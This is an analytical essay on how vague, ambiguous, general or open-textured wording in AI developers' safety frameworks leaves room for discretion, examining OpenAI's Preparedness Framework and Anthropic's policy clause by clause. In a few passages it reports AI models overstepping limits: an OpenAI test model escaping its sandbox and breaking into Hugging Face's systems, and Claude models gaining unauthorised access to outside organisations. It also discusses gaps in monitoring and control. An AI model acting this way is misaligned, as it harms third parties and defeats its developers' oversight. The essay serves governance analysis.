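# Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and open texture in AI safety commitments

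## What safety frameworks promise and four ways their wording leaves room

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do about the results. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it. The best-known examples of such frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

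A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that bind the developer to a practice, including any conditions attached. Regulators, auditors and journalists consult these statements to find out what a developer has promised. The wording often leaves the developer latitude, meaning room to act in different ways without clearly breaking the text. Some latitude is sensible, because nobody can specify every detail of how to test a model that does not exist yet. Latitude can come from ambiguity, vagueness, generality or open texture, which legal philosophy distinguishes. Each needs its own drafting remedy, meaning a change of wording or procedure that removes or limits it. For example, a definition that picks between two meanings of a word does not help if the problem is that the word covers ten different methods.

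### The chain from threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks connect four elements in sequence. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm more likely. An evaluation tests whether the model can do it. The result is the developer's finding on whether the model has reached the threshold, and the required safeguard is what the developer must then put in place. A commitment's trigger is the part that says when the duty applies ("if a model reaches this level"). Not every framework follows this sequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, safeguards on deployment in all twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight.

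OpenAI's Preparedness Framework v2, dated 15 April 2025, follows the chain fairly closely. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

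Testing begins with automated evaluations, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a threshold may be near. "Deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, can follow. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which weighs the scores together with all other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In all three areas, the table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A forum post on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that these responses did not exist yet.

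The instruction became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in part of its training and stricter security rules for all work on Astra. Many Astra workloads stopped until they could meet the new rules, while some training and evaluation went ahead. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI formally concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Even a reader who knew everything OpenAI did in August could still be unsure whether it halted further development, as its table requires, because the answer depends on how much "further development" covers and on when a safeguard counts as "specified".

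Anthropic has loosened the commitment, made in earlier versions of its policy, to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and in version 3.4 (8 July 2026) Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now relies heavily on Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months and in which it must explain why it considers the remaining risks justified.

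The result also does not have to be a test score. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, and one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) notes that this filing is consistent with a document published a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the same threshold.

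### Which versions are in force

Developers revise these texts often, so citing a clause without its version and date is of little use. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version still retrievable and counted nine from Anthropic, four from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI.

Anthropic's latest known text is version 3.4, the fifth of 2026. OpenAI's is still v2, although the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the decision to the findings about Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated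 what the model could do. OpenAI gave no date for the new text, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The company classed Astra as Critical in September under the existing thresholds.

Google DeepMind's case is less certain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 3.0 as current in December 2025. Zhu counts four versions, but the numbering up to 3.0 suggests only three, so a later version may have replaced it.

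Some developers now have a separate compliance document alongside their safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in v2. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, which it revised several times between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Zhu. It is therefore worth checking which document a quotation comes from, as well as which version.

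### Four kinds of latitude

**Ambiguity.** A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. A notice that a club meets "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. Both readings are definite, so a member who turns up on the wrong day has followed a different rule rather than misjudged a close case. Ambiguity therefore leaves discretion over which rule applies.

Anthropic's November announcement raises a question of this sort. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the company can meet that threshold through its overall rate of progress, which is not a property of any one model. It is therefore unclear whether every current model has become highly capable or whether none counts until it crosses the threshold by itself. The answer matters because Anthropic must obtain an external review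 whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model.

**Vagueness.** A term is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. If a restaurant admits no young children after eight in the evening, a toddler is clearly excluded and a sixteen-year-old is clearly allowed, but a nine-year-old is a borderline case. Knowing the child's exact age would not settle the question, because a borderline case stays doubtful even when all the relevant facts are known. Vagueness therefore leaves discretion over how to classify such cases. In OpenAI's v2, the High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools of 2021. A trial could measure the assistance precisely and still not show whether it was meaningful.

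**Generality.** A term is general if it clearly covers many different things and does not say which of them is required. A guest asked to bring a dessert may bring cake, fruit or ice cream. The meaning of "dessert" is clear, and cake clearly counts as one, but the host has let the guest choose how to meet the request. The word "safeguards" works this way in v2. As safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI mentions training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and restricting access to trusted users, and adds that these examples are not a definitive checklist. A sentence can also be both general and vague. In a duty to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, "safeguards" is general and "sufficiently" is vague.

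**Open texture** is the possibility that a term that is clear for all familiar cases will become unclear when an unforeseen kind of case appears. Suppose a family bans phones at the dinner table in 2005, and the rule gives no trouble for years until somebody comes to dinner wearing a watch that takes calls. The parents have to decide whether the rule covers the watch, and they will probably consider what the rule was for. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea, and H.L.A. Hart brought it into the theory of law.

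The Hugging Face incident may be an example. OpenAI's duties in v2 depend partly on whether it deploys a model, and whether it does so internally or externally. A model under test that escapes and acts on another company's computers fits neither category well. OpenAI did foresee that a model might get past a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it, but the list of covered deployments in v2 does not include cases where a model escapes without OpenAI deploying it.

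Real cases do not always fit just one category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses the English case of Garner v Burr, reported in 1951. Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that the rules existed partly to protect road surfaces and that the Act was aimed at anything on wheels behind a tractor. The word was in doubt even though everyone knew all the facts, which suggests vagueness. But the case also suggests open texture, because quite possibly nobody in Parliament had ever thought about poultry sheds on wheels. The difference matters mainly to the drafter, who can look for borderline cases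 when writing but cannot list the cases that nobody has thought of.

### Where the distinction comes from

The four categories are a selection from a larger literature. Waldron's *Vagueness in law and language* (1994) gives a philosophical account of the problems of meaning behind the American "void-for-vagueness" doctrine, under which courts strike down laws too unclear for people to follow. It separates ambiguity from vagueness and adds a category that is not among the four, contestability, where people who use a word such as "cruel" may disagree about the standard it sets and not just about marginal cases. Timothy Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) has a longer list of sources of indeterminacy, including open texture and contestability, and argues that vagueness is a feature of the law itself and not merely of its language. Reed Dickerson's article "The Diseases of Legislative Language"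 (1964), written for people who draft statutes, separates ambiguity, vagueness and generality because ambiguity is almost always a mistake, whereas a drafter may well want a vague or a general term.

These authors draw the lines between categories differently. Contestability is the most awkward case for safety frameworks, which are full of evaluative words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". With only four categories, these words have to go under vagueness. That is defensible, since they do have borderline cases, but it obscures another source of disagreement. Two experts who disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient may disagree about how much risk is tolerable at all, and describing the safeguard more precisely will not resolve that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats evaluative language and vague language separately. Authors also use "open texture" differently. Waismann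 meant the mere possibility of future vagueness, while Hart often used the term for ordinary borderline cases as well.

In everyday usage, people apply these terms more loosely, calling a text "vague" when it is merely general and "ambiguous" when it is unclear in any way. In v2, for example, OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say "in cases of ambiguity" about whether the framework covers a model. Most of these doubts will be about vagueness, because the test is whether a deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold.

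### Freedom that remains when every word is clear

Even if every term in a framework had a single, sharp meaning and the drafters had foreseen every case, three things would still give a developer room to act.

The first is the weak verb. In v2, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" seek independent expert opinion. The meaning is clear, but OpenAI cannot break this commitment, because the group is free not to seek any. xAI's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, outlines procedures that the company "may utilize". "Aim to" is slightly stronger, because it at least requires an attempt. Anthropic, for example, will "aim to minimize redactions" in its Risk Reports. It also states that the goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". Zhu ranks commitments from "must" down to "may" and places plain statements in the present tense ("we test every model")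 in the top rank. Under a stricter definition, which counts only statements that bind someone, those in the lowest rank would not be commitments.

Whether a sentence commits a company to anything can depend on its verb. In v2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level while v2 was still in force. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had only stated an expectation, but a reader in 2025 could easily have taken the sentence for a promise.

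The frameworks also contain escape clauses, which release the developer from a duty under stated conditions. In the clearest example in v2, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The scope of this exception is unclear because "meaningfully" is as vague here as it is in the thresholds. In a milder version, Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with its Risk Reports, or else tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations.

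Finally, the developer can change the text. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

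Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and this was more common for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). These figures include cases where the developer mentioned the commitment but not how it had changed; without those cases, the 64% falls to 30%. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. California's law requires large developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks, but neither it nor the European code of practice requires them to list each changed commitment. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision since version 2.2, which lets readers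 find the changed words.

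## How to tell which kind of latitude a clause contains

One clause in a safety framework can contain several kinds of latitude, often in different parts of the same sentence. It helps to take the clause apart first and then put the same questions to each part, in this order:

1. Split the clause into the actor (who has the duty), the trigger (when it applies), the action (what the actor must do) and the standard (how well the actor must do it).
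2. Ambiguity: do two paraphrases of the part give opposite verdicts on the same clear facts?
3. Vagueness: does a series of small steps lead from a clear case to a clear non-case?
4. Generality: would many different acts all clearly comply?
5. Open texture: does an invented but possible case make a term doubtful that was clear until then?

### Splitting the clause

The clause on outside testing in Preparedness Framework v2 shows why it is useful to split a clause into actor, trigger, action and standard. OpenAI undertakes to "work with third parties to evaluate safeguards" if it deems that a deployment warrants such testing and if high-quality testing is available. The actor is OpenAI, the trigger is the two conditions, and the action is working with third parties. The clause has no standard, so a brief review and a month of attacks on the safeguards would both satisfy it. "Third parties"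 is general, since a university and a security firm both clearly qualify, while "high quality" is vague. The words "if we deem" are clear, but they make the trigger depend on OpenAI's own judgement. A critic who called the whole clause vague and asked for a definition of "high quality" would leave most of OpenAI's discretion in place.

The split can also show that a part is missing. Elsewhere in v2, "covered systems" that reach High capability "must have safeguards" before deployment. The subject of that sentence is software, which cannot owe anybody a duty, and the sentence does not name anyone who has to build the safeguards. Other passages partly fill this gap by naming who assesses the safeguards and who makes the final decision.

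### Why ambiguity comes first

A reader has to know which meaning is intended before asking about vagueness, generality or open texture, because those questions all concern which cases a meaning covers. Suppose a framework requires new tests when a model's success rate, now 50 per cent, rises by roughly 20 per cent or more. "Roughly" is vague, but the borderline cases lie around 60 per cent if the drafter meant a fifth of the old rate, and around 70 per cent if the drafter meant percentage points. A score of 63 per cent would clearly trigger the requirement on the first reading but not on the second. A reader who started with "roughly" would look for borderline cases around one of these figures and might never notice the other.

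Both paraphrases must be meanings the words already have. Otherwise every vague term would count as ambiguous. "Young child", for example, can be sharpened to "under eight" or "under ten", which classify a nine-year-old differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes an ambiguous phrase, which definitely has both meanings, from a vague one, whose sharper versions are only acceptable ways of making it more precise.

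Differences of purpose can mislead a reader in the same way. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, discusses two cases from the philosopher Scott Soames about a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban was meant to reduce pollution, a judge has reason to allow skateboards, and if it was meant to reduce overcrowding, a judge has reason to exclude them. "Vehicle" has the same meaning in both cases, and the judge uses the ban's purpose to decide whether it covers skateboards, which are a borderline case.

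It is just as easy to mistake generality for ambiguity. The linguists Zwicky and Sadock point out in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) that a sentence is not ambiguous merely because it fits different situations. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" doesn't specify whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, or whether she is left-handed, but it does not have a separate meaning for each possibility. Being able to add a word doesn't show ambiguity either. When "she wore a sweater" becomes "she wore a white sweater", the added word could be choosing between two meanings or supplying a missing detail, and the result would look the same. So "deployment" is not ambiguous merely because a drafter could write "internal" or "external" before it.

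### The linguists' tests and where they fail

Linguists have developed tests for separating ambiguity from generality. In the contradiction test, one sentence both applies a word to something and denies that the word applies. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true of the side of a river. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, even though an aunt can be on the mother's or the father's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as good evidence that "bank" is ambiguous and "aunt" is merely general.

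The conjunction test applies one use of the word to two things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" means "not dark" for the colours and "not heavy" for the feathers. The ellipsis test leaves the word out the second time, and the omitted words have to keep the meaning they had before. One of Zwicky and Sadock's examples, "I wouldn't call her a cab, but George might", therefore cannot mean that the speaker would not phone for a taxi for her but George might say that she is one.

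These tests also work on simple sentences about safety. "The chess club meets biweekly, and so does the choir" cannot mean that the club meets twice a week and the choir every two weeks. But "OpenAI has safeguards, and so does Anthropic" is natural even if one company filters answers and the other restricts access. This suggests that "biweekly" is ambiguous and "safeguards" is general.

The ellipsis and conjunction tests become unreliable when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. Suppose the speaker of "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" saw a male and Harold saw a female. The sentence is true if "dog" has its broad meaning both times, so we can't tell whether the word could also have a different meaning each time. As Zwicky and Sadock explain, these tests will always suggest generality in such cases, whether or not the word is ambiguous. The contradiction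 test does better here, because "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense. Safety frameworks can raise the same problem. "Deployment", for example, can mean any use of a model or only its release to customers, and every release is also a use.

Polysemy, where one word has several related senses, causes a different difficulty. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, because the ideas provoke thought while the paper has yellowed. But "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking although yellowed with age" sounds fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair as a problem for the conjunction test, since the senses are the same in both sentences and only the connecting words differ. "Model" may behave similarly. It can mean the file of numbers that a thief might copy or the running system that answers users, and a writer can easily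 switch between them within a sentence.

Words that depend on context can also look ambiguous. "Tall" has one meaning, which needs a comparison group. But if James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet one who is tall for a jockey, it is slightly strange to report that James and Jane want to meet a tall man.

Sarcasm also produces false positives. It is hard to use "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" to mock Grobman and praise Chomsky. Taken at face value, the test would therefore give "genius" a second meaning, something like "complete idiot". Zwicky and Sadock instead attribute the difficulty to listeners' expectation that a speaker who has stopped being sincere will continue to be insincere. Sarcasm is rare in safety frameworks but common among their critics. Someone who complains that a company's "evaluation isn't an evaluation" probably means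 that it was a bad one, so the complaint isn't evidence that the word has a second meaning.

Finally, the tests rely on what sounds right, and competent speakers disagree. Linguists have argued over whether "John cut his arm with a knife, and so did Harry" can describe one accident and one deliberate injury. George Lakoff rejected the mixed interpretation, two other linguists accepted it, and Zwicky and Sadock found it questionable at best. Linguists also dispute the line between ambiguity and generality. *Intuitions and Ambiguity Tests* (1987) defends another test for drawing that line, to which Zwicky and Sadock had objected, but concedes that an earlier paper by the same author was unclear about generality.

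The question about opposite verdicts should therefore be the main test for a safety framework. The linguists' tests are a useful check, especially when a supposed ambiguity might only be a missing detail. They are little help in working out which reading the drafter intended, and how much readers would agree on the results is a separate question.

### Questions to ask once the reading is fixed

A reader can test a term for vagueness by changing a clear case a little at a time until it becomes a clear non-case, or the reverse. If no step looks like the boundary, the term is vague. Silk adapts an example from Timothy Endicott about bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make a tyre bald. It would follow that no tyre is ever bald and that nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about where this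 argument goes wrong, but the test does not depend on the answer.

A numerical cut-off usually stops such a series. For instance, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework depends on specific legal thresholds for computing power, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not. A precise number can still be a poor measure of danger.

The series should vary only one thing. Tyre wear varies along a single scale, but an AI agent can become much better at writing software and slightly worse at searching for information. Whether it has improved overall depends on how much each task counts. Silk distinguishes this problem, which arises when a term has several dimensions, from vagueness. A reader who confuses the two may ask for a cut-off when the text first needs a way to weigh the tasks.

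The test for generality is whether several different acts would all clearly comply. Doubtful cases would only show vagueness. A general term in the required action gives the developer a choice, since it can meet a duty to have safeguards, for example, in many ways. A general term in the trigger often leaves the developer less room, because it extends the duty to more situations. If a duty applies to "any vehicle", then cars, lorries and buses all trigger it, and the owner cannot choose which of them counts.

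The test for open texture comes last because it only makes sense for a term that has been clear so far. It uses an invented case, which should differ in kind from the familiar ones, usually by separating features that have always gone together. A case that is only a little further along a familiar scale would be another borderline case.

Almost any term passes this test if the reader can imagine any case at all, so the test is more informative when limited to cases that could happen while the current version is in force. Failing to think of such a case proves little, because the drafter presumably didn't think of one either.

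### The coverage rule for agentic systems

Section 3.2 of Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025) gives a general rule for when the framework applies, followed by four examples. OpenAI applies the framework when it starts or updates a deployment and there is a "plausible chance" that the system will cross one of the capability thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the deployment's risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could cause severe harm, what protections OpenAI plans and how well they work. One of the four examples is "any agentic system" that "represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including "significant agents deployed only internally". An agentic system is, roughly, one that carries out a task over several steps instead of just answering a question.

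Nearly all of the coverage rule describes the trigger, so any latitude in it affects whether OpenAI's duties arise at all. The actor is OpenAI, and the action, set out in the next section of the document, is to run the automated evaluations before deployment and report the results. The standard comes from the previous section, where OpenAI says that its evaluations are intended to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract.

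The wording does not settle whose "capability frontier" counts. Suppose OpenAI builds an agent that completes twice as many tasks as its own best earlier agent, but fewer than a competitor's existing agent. The new agent is a substantial increase if the frontier is OpenAI's, but no increase if it is the whole industry's, so people who agree on the scores can still reach opposite verdicts.

The ellipsis and conjunction tests cannot help here, for the same reason they could not help with "dog": an agent that goes far beyond everyone's best also goes far beyond OpenAI's best. A linguist might deny that the phrase is ambiguous. Norvig notes in *Dimensions of Ambiguity* that "I'll do it tomorrow" is linguistically unambiguous, although it does not by itself settle who will do what, or when. "Frontier" could likewise have one meaning, the furthest point that some group has reached, with the group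 left out. For somebody reading the rule, the omission still has the same effect as ambiguity, because it leaves two definite rules and OpenAI has to choose one. Calling the phrase general, so that an advance on either frontier is enough, would not avoid the choice, because the rule would then be the same as if only OpenAI's frontier counted.

The narrower comparison with OpenAI's own systems seems the better reading. The general rule depends on whether an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks, and those reports are OpenAI's. OpenAI also tends to say so when it means other companies' models in v2, as in the passages on "non-OpenAI deployments" and on competitors without comparable safeguards. But people commonly use "frontier AI" for the most advanced systems in the whole field, and v2 uses the phrase that way too. It is also unclear whether "OpenAI's frontier" includes unreleased systems.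 In August 2026, an agent could have been well ahead of everything OpenAI had released and still behind Astra, which was in development.

The list of examples is also ambiguous, though less obviously. It could mean that every item on it is automatically covered, or that an item is covered only if it also satisfies the general rule. An agent might be far better than its predecessors at editing films but have no plausible chance of reaching a threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The framework would cover that agent on the first reading but not on the second.

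The difference could also matter for hacking agents. Once a Safeguards Report addresses the risks of a model at the Critical level, a stronger agent has no higher cyber threshold to reach. OpenAI could argue that the general rule no longer applies to the stronger agent, although that agent might well create risks that the old report does not address. The phrase "examples of such covered deployments" supports the automatic-coverage reading, because it presents every item as already covered.

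Once the reader has chosen a frontier, "substantial" is clearly vague. Completing one more task in a thousand is not a substantial increase, completing twice as many is, and no single extra task marks the boundary. "Plausible chance" is vague in the same way, so an agent that just misses the example may also be a borderline case under the general rule. "Significant", in the parenthesis, is vague too, since it seems to exclude minor internal agents from the example but gives no test for which agents are minor.

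"Agentic system" is general because it clearly covers agents that write software, book travel or run laboratory equipment. Since the phrase is in the trigger and follows "any", a strong enough agent of any of these types is covered, so this breadth gives OpenAI little freedom. But the phrase is also vague. A chatbot that looks up one web page before answering is hardly an agent, a system that works unsupervised for a day clearly is, and many systems fall in between.

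"Deployed" is clear in ordinary cases. OpenAI deploys an agent externally when it gives customers access, and internally when it puts the agent to work for its own staff. But suppose an agent already at work inside the company starts a second, more capable agent on the company's computers, and no employee has decided to put the second agent into use. The second agent is doing work inside OpenAI, but it is doubtful whether OpenAI has deployed it, because until now systems have been put to work only when someone decided to use them.

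The model that broke into Hugging Face during testing raised a similar doubt. One passage of v2 does apply before deployment, since OpenAI will bring a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) under the framework if its forecasts and threat models justify this. But that depends on the forecasts being right, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped. Drafters can hardly call such cases unforeseen any more. In July 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Constantin reports.

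OpenAI has since distinguished research from deployment more clearly, without amending v2. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) separates the settings where OpenAI trains and tests models from those where customers use released ones. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. If "deployed" in v2 follows the same division, a model under test is not deployed. That makes the word clearer but leaves an escaped test model outside the coverage rule unless OpenAI has chosen a checkpoint for coverage.

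Some of OpenAI's newer measures do not depend on the word "deployment". According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". That wording covers training whether or not a deployment follows, though it again does not specify whose frontier counts.

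## Ambiguity and how to remove it

An ambiguous commitment has only a few possible readings, usually two, each of them a complete rule, but the choice between them can determine whether a duty applies to a whole class of models. The developer can publish the text without choosing, then pick a reading after it has built a model and knows which one it can satisfy.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025) required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant something else.

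### Words, structure, reference and layout

Sometimes a single word creates the ambiguity. In v2, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. "Including" can introduce a few examples or a complete list. A model that made human hackers fifty times faster without automating anything could be High if these are examples, but not if the list is complete. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* took the definition to require automation, and raised a concern about models that would greatly help human attackers before reaching that point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls the two kinds of automation "these two routes",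 which also fits a complete list better.

The structure of a sentence can be ambiguous even if each word has only one meaning. One way for a model to reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold is to develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. This could mean that the model needs exploits of every severity level in each system, or only that its exploits must cover every level across all the systems together. On both readings it needs at least one exploit of the highest severity. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, therefore had some doubt whether the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had reached the threshold, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). The article attributes this to vague language, but a precise scale of severity would not settle whether a model must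 cover the scale in every system. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September, its summary of the threshold did not mention severity.

Reference is ambiguous when a reader cannot tell what a word such as "this", "such" or "it" stands for. Long-range autonomy is a capability category that OpenAI is still researching. In v2, OpenAI writes that it will decide "how this should influence our governance" as the category matures. "This" could mean the category or a finding that a particular model has the capability. The difference matters little here, but an unclear reference in a trigger can change which models the trigger covers.

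Finally, layout can create an ambiguity that no single sentence contains. A table may put a condition in one column and the duty in the next, so readers have to decide whether the condition applies to the duty. A cross-reference creates the same problem if it points to a passage with a condition that the original clause lacks. Drafters easily miss these cases because they tend to check a table cell by cell.

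A clause with *n* independent ambiguities, each with two meanings, can have up to 2ⁿ readings, so three ambiguities can produce eight different rules.

### The disputed row

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about the layout of v2's main table. The row for High cybersecurity capability lists the risks in one column and the safeguards in another. OpenAI describes two risks. One is that attackers could automate and scale up the kinds of attack they already carry out. The other is that a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing them.

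In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The entry does not mention autonomy, so the row has two readings:

- **Unconditional:** OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability.
- **Conditional:** OpenAI needs them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

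GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The company was also using the model internally, and based its defence on the model's autonomy rather than the scale of that use. On the unconditional reading, it therefore needed safeguards good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a misaligned model escaping human control and causing severe harm. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but asynchronously, so actions did not have to wait for the monitor to check them. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, so it is hard to see how the company complied on this reading. On the conditional reading, it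 did not need the safeguards as long as the model lacked long-range autonomy.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because v2 lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Even on the unconditional reading, OpenAI could have tried to meet its duty by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. But it would have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report and convince the Safety Advisory Group that the evidence was good enough. On the conditional reading, OpenAI has no such duty until somebody finds that the model is autonomous.

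### What the Long-range Autonomy row adds

A second table in v2 covers research categories, which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track as closely as the main three. The row for long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if "a model" has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. Here "a model" probably means a model with long-range autonomy, because otherwise the requirement would cover every model with High or Critical capability and have nothing to do with its row. If so, a highly autonomous model that was High only in biology would need the report, although the biology row does not mention misalignment.

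This row gives some support to the unconditional reading. If the second table already requires a misalignment report for a model with both capabilities, the cybersecurity entry adds little on the conditional reading. On the unconditional reading, the cybersecurity row covers models without long-range autonomy, and the second table extends the protection to other kinds of capability. However, the column in the second table is headed "Potential response", which could mean a response OpenAI will make if the capability appears, or one it might decide to adopt. In the second case, the row creates no duty, and the cybersecurity entry is no longer redundant on the conditional reading.

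The main support for the conditional reading is the risk column. OpenAI requires safeguards that minimise the risk "associated" with a threshold, and the only risk from a misaligned model listed in the High cybersecurity row depends on autonomy. If a model lacked autonomy, the safeguards would have no such risk to minimise.

The unconditional reading is still the more natural one, since a reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the column that lists it. But the conditional reading predates February 2026. Ten months earlier, just after v2 came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The forum post is highly critical of OpenAI, so there was no reason to look for a lenient interpretation.

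### OpenAI's position and its critics

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card of 5 February 2026 that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High model needed the safeguards. It said that it had intended the conditional meaning and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson later said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company was confident that it had complied with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

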